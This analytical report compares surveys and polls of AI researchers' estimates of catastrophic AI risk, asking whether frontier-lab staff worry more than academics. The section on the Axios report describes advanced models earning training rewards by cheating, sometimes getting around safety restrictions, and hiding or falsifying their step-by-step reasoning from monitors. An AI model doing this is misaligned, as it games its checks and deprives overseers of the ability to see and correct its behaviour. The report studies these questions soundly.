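Conitzer remembers that at a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, in California, it was easy to tell apart the people from the technology industry, the academics, and the futurists who wanted to know when the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics disliked such speculation because earlier generations of AI researchers had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. In 2026 he found people harder to tell apart. He writes that academics are still "a bit more cautious" about predicting the future, but that AI can already do so much that little speculation is necessary.

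The organisers put Conitzer in a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list, and everyone who stayed was sceptical too. Their suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI. Another was to make sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

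He attributes the range to people having different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, others AI that runs factories and acts in the physical world by itself, and others AI whose decisions people couldn't understand at all.

This is one person's impression of a meeting that a safety nonprofit organised, and people who go to such meetings are more worried than most. It can't show what academics in general think. But Conitzer attended both meetings as an academic, so his sense that the old divisions have blurred is some evidence that they have.

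Conitzer also uses a simple game to examine why people might go ahead with something they consider dangerous. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and each project that starts causes expected damage *r* to both players. Starting therefore changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does, so each does better by starting whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above ½. When *r* is between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players start even though both would be better off if neither did.

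Conitzer thinks most people at the event would put *r* far above 1.5. At that level, starting a project harms even the player who starts it, so neither should. The result changes if two projects are no more dangerous than one, for instance because self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does. Each player may then reason that the other's project has already created the risk, and both may start even when *r* is 1.5. A lab researcher could reason the same way and keep working on something they think is very dangerous, so choosing to work at a frontier lab is poor evidence that someone considers the risk small.

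### Naming a worry instead of a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but that survey used a very different kind of question. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers since 2020, offered no payment, and received 4,260 usable responses. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The usable responses came from 4.3% of those invited, in line with the 4% that AI Impacts cited in its criticism.

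In total, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories each. About 125 people (3.4%) gave answers in the existential risk category.

People who fear losing control of AI could also appear in four neighbouring categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, so at most about one researcher in eight chose a worry of this type. The share could be lower because some people may appear in more than one category.

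O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they object to asking researchers for probabilities. They think this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Responsible AI UK says the answers are valuable for showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks now, not as predictions.

The objection has some force, because many people have no probability in mind until they are asked for one, and an open question can't give anyone the idea of extinction. But an open question about people's main worry doesn't show what else concerns them. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 10% chance. If the researchers who answered the London team held the same views, at most about one in eleven of that 38% named existential risk as their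 main worry. Even on the generous count, it would be less than a third.

The two surveys were less than a year apart and sampled similar populations, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between naming a worry and estimating a probability.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to name hype (7% versus 4%) and jobs (9% versus 7%) as their main worry. Almost no company researchers mentioned the environment, and they were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Existential risk isn't among the sector differences that the team reports. With so many categories compared, one or two differences could arise by chance. The gap on jobs is small enough to be one of them, but the gap on hype is more convincing.

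That gap may reflect who the company researchers were. In the full sample, people who didn't think AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did to name hype (10% against 2%) and less likely to name existential risk or alignment (1% against 5%). An industry group that worries about hype therefore looks more like AGI sceptics than like the frontier lab researchers in the 2025 interviews, which is consistent with most industry researchers working outside frontier labs.

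The London survey and the interviews also differ on whether people closer to the technology are more certain about it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a prediction from sociology that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away, and they see their results as support. In the interviews, the people closest to the most advanced systems were more confident, at least about where AI research was heading. Both findings could be right, because 77% of the London sample worked at universities or research organisations. Most of them were close to AI research in general but not to the systems the labs were building.

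Two older surveys used other kinds of question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Field notes that their median date for human-level AI was 2060. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 480 people who work on language processing, and 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. These figures combine company and university researchers, and both surveys took place before ChatGPT, so they are mainly of historical interest here.

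### Questions about precautions and pace

In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) treated "AGI lab" as a separate category. They sent a survey to 92 experts at AGI labs, at universities and in civil society, and got replies from 51, who rated 50 statements about what the labs should do. On average the respondents agreed with all 50, and 98% agreed that labs should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. Respondents from the labs agreed more strongly, on average, than those from universities or civil society.

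Support for a precaution depends on its burden and usefulness as well as on the size of the risk, so this result doesn't show that lab staff fear catastrophe more. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% might well support outside audits because they are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent. An academic who puts it at 20% might be lukewarm about the same audits because they don't trust a company to act on the results. The team also chose leading experts in safety and governance, so the lab respondents were unlikely to be typical engineers. The result is good evidence that people at the labs who work on these issues don't take safety lightly, but it tells us very little about the probability they would put on extinction.

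Support for slowing AI is also an imperfect guide to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Sandle presents the survey majority for slowing or stopping frontier development as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Some researchers in that majority may fear extinction, but others may be worried about jobs or cyberattacks. Someone could also put the risk of extinction at 10% and still oppose a slowdown, for example because a less careful competitor might take the lead. The overall share doesn't show whether company researchers and academics agreed, and it could hide a considerable difference between employers. In Field's survey, the safety researchers mostly wanted to wait, while the industry respondents were divided.

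## Surveys of AI safety researchers by employer

Field's survey included only seven or eight safety researchers, too few to divide by employer. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) gives a breakdown by employer. In May 2021, four years before Field's survey, Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk at labs, universities, nonprofits and a funder for two probabilities. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field.

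### Who answered and what Bensinger asked

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. A staff member at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy passed it on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics.

About 117 people received the survey, and 44 (38%) answered. The number of recipients is least certain for OpenAI, where employee Beth Barnes posted the survey in a Slack channel with 85 members and told them to reply only if they fitted Bensinger's description. The 117 includes her guess at how many of them fitted it.

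Both questions asked for the chance that the future's overall value "will be drastically less than it could have been". They named different causes:

- The research question named "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research".
- The misalignment question named "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

A note explained that the research question compared our future with that of a similar world that had put enormous effort into technical safety, such as ten thousand well-coordinated researchers working for 200 years. Bensinger added the misalignment question because some people might think AI would remain very dangerous even after all that work. Answers to the misalignment question had a median of 30% and a mean of 40%, compared with 20% and 30% for the research question.

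Neither question mentioned extinction or set a deadline. A future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost most of what they could have achieved would count under either. Bensinger later said that he would count even the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, whereas Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, counts only cases where very little of that potential remains. One respondent who answered 20% to both questions wrote that the figure would have been lower if the wording had covered only outcomes such as the destruction of the world. The medians of 20% and 30% therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the 5% that published AI researchers gave for extinction or severe disempowerment.

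### The answers for each organisation

Bensinger released the individual answers without names, and 27 of the 44 respondents stated their employer. The figures in the table are calculated from those answers.

| Employer stated | Respondents | Research question: median / mean | Misalignment question: median / mean | Lowest and highest misalignment answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% / 13% | 26% / 21% | 2% to 30% |
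| DeepMind | 0 | None | None | None |
| FHI | 10 | 10% / 19% | 15% / 27% | 10% to 56% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% / 39% | 39% / 39% | 15% to 63% |
| MIRI | 5 | 80% / 70% | 70% / 80% | 66% to 98% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% / 16% | 42.5% / 35% | 6% to 50% |
| No employer stated | 16 | 20% / 33% | 35% / 45% | 3% to 95% |

A seventeenth person without a stated employer gave ranges instead of single numbers, from 10% to 50% on the research question and from 10% to 90% on the misalignment question.

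Despite the small sample, MIRI staff clearly gave higher estimates than staff at other organisations on the misalignment question. The lowest estimate from MIRI's five respondents was 66%, and the highest from the 22 respondents elsewhere was 63%. If employer had no bearing on the answers, the chance of MIRI's respondents giving the five highest estimates would be about 1 in 80,000.

*Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (Bensinger, 2021) published the questions a few days before the results. One reader guessed that the average answer on misalignment would be 60% at MIRI and between 8% and 18% at each of the other organisations. All the guesses were too low, but they correctly put MIRI at the top, so the MIRI gap isn't a coincidence noticed afterwards.

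### Are lab staff less worried than nonprofit staff?

The nine people at MIRI and Open Philanthropy gave a mean of 60% on the misalignment question, almost three times OpenAI's 21%. Most of that gap comes from MIRI. The four people at Open Philanthropy gave a mean of 35%, and one of them answered 6%.

A fairer comparison leaves out MIRI and sets OpenAI's six people against the 16 at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. The medians are nearly identical, at 12.5% for both groups on the research question and 26% for OpenAI against 25% for the others on the misalignment question. OpenAI's means are lower, at 13% against 21% on the research question and 21% against 30% on the misalignment question. The means differ because half of the 16 gave misalignment answers above 30%, while nobody at OpenAI did. If employers were shuffled at random among these 22 people, the gap in the misalignment means would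 be at least this large roughly a quarter of the time.

Respondents from different organisations also did different kinds of work. They could tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research, and another for governance or strategy. Across the whole survey, the median misalignment answer was 35% among those who ticked only the technical box and 16.5% among those who ticked only the governance box. Five of the six respondents at OpenAI were technical researchers, compared with three of the ten at FHI and none of the four at Open Philanthropy. An employer's estimates could be lower just because more of its respondents worked on governance or strategy.

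The gap is wider among technical researchers alone. The five at OpenAI gave a mean of 20% on the misalignment question, and the five at FHI and CHAI gave 37%. This is the survey's best evidence that safety researchers at a lab were less worried than their university counterparts, but it is very fragile because the university mean would fall to 22% without the two most worried researchers.

The people who didn't state an employer are a bigger problem, because they gave some of the highest answers and any of them could have worked at a lab. If the two who answered 92% and 95% on the misalignment question were at OpenAI, its mean would rise from 21% to 39%. Some may have recently left OpenAI, and there is no obvious right way to classify such people. DeepMind is missing either because nobody there replied or because those who did left the employer box blank. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff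 founded in 2021, wasn't on Bensinger's list, though some of its first employees may have received the survey because they had recently left OpenAI.

Bensinger expected at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind to assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his research question. Only 58% of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of these employers did so. Ten of the 15 technical researchers did: all five at MIRI, two of five at OpenAI and three of five at the two universities.

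Bensinger suggested that some respondents might have given higher answers because they knew he thought the risk was high, or because he worked at MIRI. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) objected to citing a survey of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers working on long-term AI without mentioning selection effects. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on it. This objection is strong when someone uses the results to show how dangerous AI is, or to compare safety researchers with the field as a whole. It matters less for comparisons between employers, since everyone invited had chosen similar work. Selection would still matter if pessimists preferred MIRI to OpenAI, and that preference is probably a large part of why MIRI's answers were so high.

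### A broader question that drew lower answers

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett had run a similar survey in August 2020. They sent it to 135 researchers at twelve safety and governance organisations, plus some independent researchers, and 75 people replied (56%). Their list included MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but not OpenAI or DeepMind, so the survey can't show what lab staff thought.

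The survey asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, defined very broadly to include wars, deliberate misuse, misaligned systems, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Misalignment is only one way for this to happen, so the estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's. They were much lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%.

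Individual answers to the survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2021 blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median estimate for a catastrophe within the next 50 years was 5%, and the mean was 12%.

One of the organisers suggested several reasons for the difference when Bensinger published his results. Some people may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition. "Drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "catastrophe", even though the two phrases were meant to describe about the same thing. Random noise may also have contributed, and Bensinger himself suggested that respondents' knowledge of his views may have too.

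Another possible reason for the gap is that MIRI staff made up five of the 27 respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only one of 43 in the other. This explains part of the gap in the means but not the gap in the medians, since removing the five known MIRI respondents lowers Bensinger's mean misalignment estimate from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%.

Bensinger thought the answer format of the 2020 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett might have pushed its estimates down. That survey offered 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%, whereas Bensinger's respondents could type in any number. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which could have led respondents to think a low answer was normal. Bensinger doubted that listing the low numbers first had made much difference. He also noted that the 2020 survey had gone to more small groups and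 to more organisations that didn't treat advanced AI as their main concern.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The list of answer options probably had only a small effect, since a respondent who believed 30% could still choose it. The wording and the mix of respondents probably mattered more.

One person who remembered taking the 2020 survey said they had felt odd giving 65% to outcomes they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%, even though they believed the survey was anonymous.

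In Bensinger's 2021 survey, where everyone answered the same question, OpenAI's median for misalignment risk was 26%, almost the same as that of the organisations other than MIRI, and its mean was lower. Comparing that 26% with the 10% median for nonprofits and universities in the 2020 survey would suggest that lab staff were more than twice as worried as everyone else, but the gap could come from combining different surveys.

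### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees before the event. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The largest cluster was between 20% and 29%, but nine people answered 70% or more.

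The published results don't identify lab staff or break responses down by employer. The 59 respondents may have included lab researchers, but the figures don't show whether those researchers were more or less worried than the rest.

The question didn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause of extinction or disempowerment. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. An estimate for AI alone could be lower than 25%, though probably not by much for this group.

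Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

Critics questioned whether the summit's guests represented the leaders of AI safety. One estimated that the invited circle accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups with different outlooks, including one around Anthropic whose members were more in favour of racing ahead with AI. An attendee replied that about half of those groups were reasonably well represented. If the Anthropic group was among those missing, even a breakdown by employer would have represented lab opinion poorly.

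The summit's 25% is close to the 30% median for misalignment in 2021 and well above the 10% from 2020. The three figures don't show that concern rose and then fell, because the questions, deadlines and respondents all changed.

### No newer breakdown by employer

No survey since Bensinger's appears to have published safety researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe broken down by employer. The direct comparison therefore rests on responses from six people at OpenAI in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT's release. It can't show what safety staff now think at OpenAI, or at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where many lab safety researchers now work.

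In 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed lab staff and academics as separate groups, but asked them what labs should do, not how likely a catastrophe was. Respondents could also choose more than one sector, so one person could count as both lab staff and an academic.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the largest group, about 125 alignment researchers, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and at nonprofits and universities. Respondents rated their agreement with statements instead of estimating the risk, and the published findings treat them as one community. Most did not think alignment research was on track to solve the alignment problem, and roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

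Almost all respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Lab safety researchers who don't read the forum would mostly have missed the survey, and they may well be less worried about AI risk than those who do.

Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict other alignment researchers' answers, and the predictions were often wrong. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought other alignment researchers did. They also expected them to see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but most did not. One employee's impression of what colleagues at a lab believe is therefore a poor substitute for asking them.

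## Polls and reports of opinion inside frontier labs

The six people at OpenAI who answered Bensinger gave their estimates more than five years ago. Anthropic polled its staff in August 2026, and a news report that November described employees' doubts about models the public hasn't seen, but neither includes a probability of catastrophe. The company Gladstone AI collected such probabilities from only a handful of lab researchers for a report published in 2024.

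### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic staff and the American public expect from AI. Anthropic polled its staff from 9 to 12 August, and 1,334 employees answered, including some from every department. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report and its appendix, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions between 11 and 23 August.

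| What people expect or report | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

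The poll of Anthropic staff covered five topics: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. The last was the closest to a question about harm. None of the questions concerned catastrophic risk, so the poll can't show how likely staff think extinction is.

Employees and US adults largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it will be able to do by 2030. That disagreement alone could make their risk estimates differ. Suppose every respondent put the chance of catastrophe this century at 5% if AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and at 1% if it can't, and each was certain which would happen. The median employee would then answer 5% and the median US adult 1%. The means would be closer, at 4.6% and 2.6%.

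The unemployment answers fit this pattern. Among both lab staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong in each group. The two groups seem to broadly agree on what capable AI would lead to but not on how soon it will arrive. This agreement may not extend to catastrophe, though, because most people can picture unemployment from experience but not a loss of control over AI.

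The 91% and the 39% aren't quite comparable. Park notes that US adults could answer "don't know" and that 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded those people, and including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff couldn't answer "don't know", though they could skip a question. The public's answers may also have been shifting quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September with 7,613 adults, the 39% rose to 44%.

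A bigger limitation for this report is that the comparison group was US adults rather than AI researchers. A machine learning professor might well have answered more like an Anthropic employee than like the average member of the public. Anthropic may also not be typical of frontier labs, since people who worry about AI may be more inclined to work there than at Meta or xAI.

An employer's poll has a big advantage over every other source in this section because it reaches people with nothing newsworthy to tell. It counts accountants and recruiters as much as the engineers who train the models, which suits a comparison of lab staff as a whole but could hide a gap between, say, the alignment team and the sales team. The poll also leaves out anyone who has quit over safety or refused to join in the first place. For example, Jacob Coxon would have been eligible in August, but not after he resigned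 in September.

If Anthropic did ask its staff about extinction, they would have reasons to answer low. A high estimate could alarm investors or turn up in a lawsuit if it leaked, and employees who own shares would bear part of the cost. They might also doubt that their answers were private. The form for an earlier staff survey, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the respondent's name, team and start date, among other details. Employees would have more to fear from putting their name to a 40% chance of human extinction than to an estimate of how often they use Claude. There could also be pressure to answer higher, because a very low number might look careless or naive at a company whose leaders often talk about danger.

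The company also chooses which questions to ask and which results to publish. Sacher and colleagues stress that the staff's answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts. Anthropic could attach the same disclaimer to answers about catastrophe, but newspapers would probably still report them as Anthropic's opinion of its own product.

### Doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that both companies' internal models were becoming so powerful that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Mills wrote that the models were far stronger than anything the companies had sold to the public, and that staff had found them difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

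The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning models write before they act, but the sources said the most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

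Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In the comments that Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed that employees had doubts or said how many shared them.

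Mills based the story on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". That is a lot for a news report, so it is very unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the dispute. But two dozen people are a tiny part of the workforce. At Anthropic alone, 1,334 employees answered the company's poll, and 24 people would be less than 2% of that number even if every source worked there.

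"Many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, out of an unstated total. Even 50 worried researchers would be a serious matter if they were the ones testing the models. The sources were presumably describing their colleagues' beliefs as well as their own, and Berg and colleagues' survey showed how unreliable such impressions can be.

Believing that a model is too dangerous to release is different from believing that a catastrophe is likely. An employee might want to withhold a model because criminals could use it to hack into hospitals, yet put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. Another might have no objection to releasing this year's model but put the chance of extinction at 30% because of the systems they expect in 2030. The demand to stop training is closer to a belief about extinction, since it makes little sense if the only danger is customers misusing the product. One researcher told Axios that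 models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that this would undermine many existing safety methods.

The report suggests a reason other than temperament or selection why lab staff and academics might reach different estimates. Employees have used models that no professor outside the company has seen. If those models behave worse than the released ones, staff's higher estimates and academics' lower ones may both be justified by the evidence each group has. A survey held in November 2026 would then partly measure who had access to the newest systems.

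Journalists hear disproportionately from people who think something is wrong. An engineer who considers the precautions adequate has little reason to risk their job by phoning a reporter. Sources who are losing an internal argument may also hope that publicity will help them win it, and because they are anonymous, they can exaggerate without consequences. But confidentiality agreements and the fear of being recognised may lead people to leave out their most alarming details. Mills's sources also complained that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, so a chief executive's public estimate could be a poor guide to what staff believe.

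### The estimates Gladstone AI collected

In February 2024 Gladstone AI finished a report for the US State Department on the national security risks of advanced AI. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote in *Defense in Depth* that they had spent thirteen months on it and talked to more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and frontier labs. They recommended emergency limits on AI development and a new regulatory agency.

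Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, reported that the team had also privately asked some experts at frontier labs to estimate the chance that an AI incident in 2024 could lead to "global and irreversible effects". The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The team warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

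The 200 interviews made the figures sound better supported than they were. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) quotes a later post in which one of the report's authors said they had put the question to only "5-10" people and described the 20% as somewhat anomalous.

These are very high estimates for a single year. A constant 4% annual chance would amount to 34% over ten years, and a 20% annual chance to 89%. When Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers in late 2023 about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline, the median answers were 5% and 10%. Either the people Gladstone asked were much more worried than the rest of the field, or they were thinking of less severe outcomes.

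The wording could easily cover something milder. Egan also cites a lab employee who told the team that releasing a certain next-generation model openly would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy". That damage might well count as global and irreversible even if nobody died. The date is also ambiguous, because the question could be read as asking whether the effects would happen in 2024 or whether an incident that year would eventually cause them. The year ended with no known disaster of this kind, which doesn't refute an estimate of 4% or even 20%.

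According to the post, the people working on the most advanced systems "gave higher numbers in every case", which may suggest that people closer to the technology worry more. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people answered and how many of them worked on those systems. If two of five respondents did, those two would give the two highest answers by chance one time in ten. If five of ten did, those five would give the five highest answers by chance only once in 252 times. Because the individual answers aren't available and the authors decided whose systems counted as the most advanced, the result is a hint at best.

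The people who talked to Gladstone were not typical lab employees either. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo 2024) quotes Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, as saying that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. A team with that reputation will mostly hear from worried people. Respondents who knew the report was for the State Department could also see that a high number might help bring about regulation. Like Bensinger at MIRI, the people collecting the answers had a view of their own. Krietzberg notes that Mark Beall, a co-author, left on the day of publication to start a political action committee for AI safety.

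Gladstone's private approach reached people who had not spoken publicly. Harris told Perrigo that many of them had stayed quiet because they thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle. A count of public warnings would leave out all of them, including some who were very worried.

### What an anonymous poll would change

Gladstone knew who had given each answer but kept the names confidential. A survey like this works only as far as respondents trust whoever holds the list. In an anonymous poll, nobody can connect an answer to a person, so an employee could write 60% or 0.01% without worrying about managers, colleagues or the press.

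Anonymity also makes a poll harder to interpret. If the organisers send out an open link, they can't be sure that respondents work at the lab or answered only once, and employees with strong opinions are the most likely to pass the link on to friends who agree with them. Respondents face no consequences for exaggerating, so someone who wants tighter regulation might answer 30% when they believe 15%. Respondents may also leave out their employer, the most important fact for a comparison, as 17 people did in Bensinger's survey. Even an anonymous respondent can feel pressure to conform, like the one who felt odd giving a high answer in the 2020 survey of safety researchers.

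An outside organisation could avoid much of this by giving every employee of a lab a single-use code, publishing the number invited, and reusing an existing question word for word. Grace and colleagues' question about long-run outcomes is probably the best candidate, because thousands of published researchers have already answered it. The organisers could ask respondents what type of work they do, but not their exact team and start date, which together would identify many people.

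This would need the lab's cooperation, and a company might not welcome the result, but it wouldn't take much of the staff's time. Anthropic collected its 1,334 answers in four days, whereas Bensinger and Gladstone together had risk estimates from at most 16 people they could identify as working at a frontier lab.

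## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys such as AI Impacts' record what people think after a few minutes, with nothing at stake. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute instead had superforecasters and specialists estimate the same risks and debate them from June to October. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the debate had barely changed either group's estimates.

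### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams, discussed the questions online, revised their forecasts and wrote up the main arguments on each side. Superforecasters and experts began debating each other only at a later stage, when, one participant recalled, they had already been participating for months. The organisers gave prizes for written reasoning that helped others forecast better.

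Dates after 2030 were too far off to score forecasts on accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. They scored higher the closer those predictions were. For example, an AI expert might put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, but predict a median of 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Those predictions are almost exactly right, so the expert would score very well, and the 10% wouldn't affect the score.

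Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the method for questions that can't otherwise be scored. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and scored others on what actually happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. The idea is that forecasters who must predict another careful group's conclusions have to consider where the evidence points. That works less well if they already know what each camp believes, as participants presumably did by the end of the tournament, because they could use that knowledge to score well without thinking any harder about AI.

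### The estimates and the people behind them

These are the median estimates for events that AI causes, where a catastrophe again means more than 10% of humanity dead within five years and extinction a population below 5,000:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
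| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The ratio between the groups' estimates is largest for the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction by 2100 is about 8 times as high.

Sampling noise alone almost certainly doesn't explain the gap. For extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end of the organisers' 95% confidence interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times for specialists. Proportionally similar intervals around the medians of 0.38% and 3% wouldn't come close to overlapping. These intervals only show where each group's median probably lies, so someone who answered 3% might still have been very unsure of it.

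The superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low, but they still considered AI about five times as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as nuclear weapons, which they put at 0.074%. However, they thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an imaginary extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks.

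The tournament can't show what lab staff believed. The organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading company and university labs, along with generalists from think tanks, but they don't say how many worked at frontier labs. There were at most 32, and probably far fewer. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he may have got to know only some of the participants.

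Two analysts classified the experts by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, but the sample also depended on who was willing to take part. The organisers recruited partly through existential risk organisations, blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The AI experts who finished were willing to spend a summer forecasting existential risks, which is not true of most professors or, presumably, of most lab engineers.

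### What example odds did to the answers

The organisers also surveyed college graduates. When the question asked for a percentage, the graduates' median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of the odds of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This difference is a reason for caution about estimates of very small probabilities in general.

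The second version both changed the answer format and added examples, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. People mostly see percentages in settings like election forecasts and odds in settings like lotteries, which may push their answers in opposite directions. Examples of very rare events may also make a tiny estimate seem normal.

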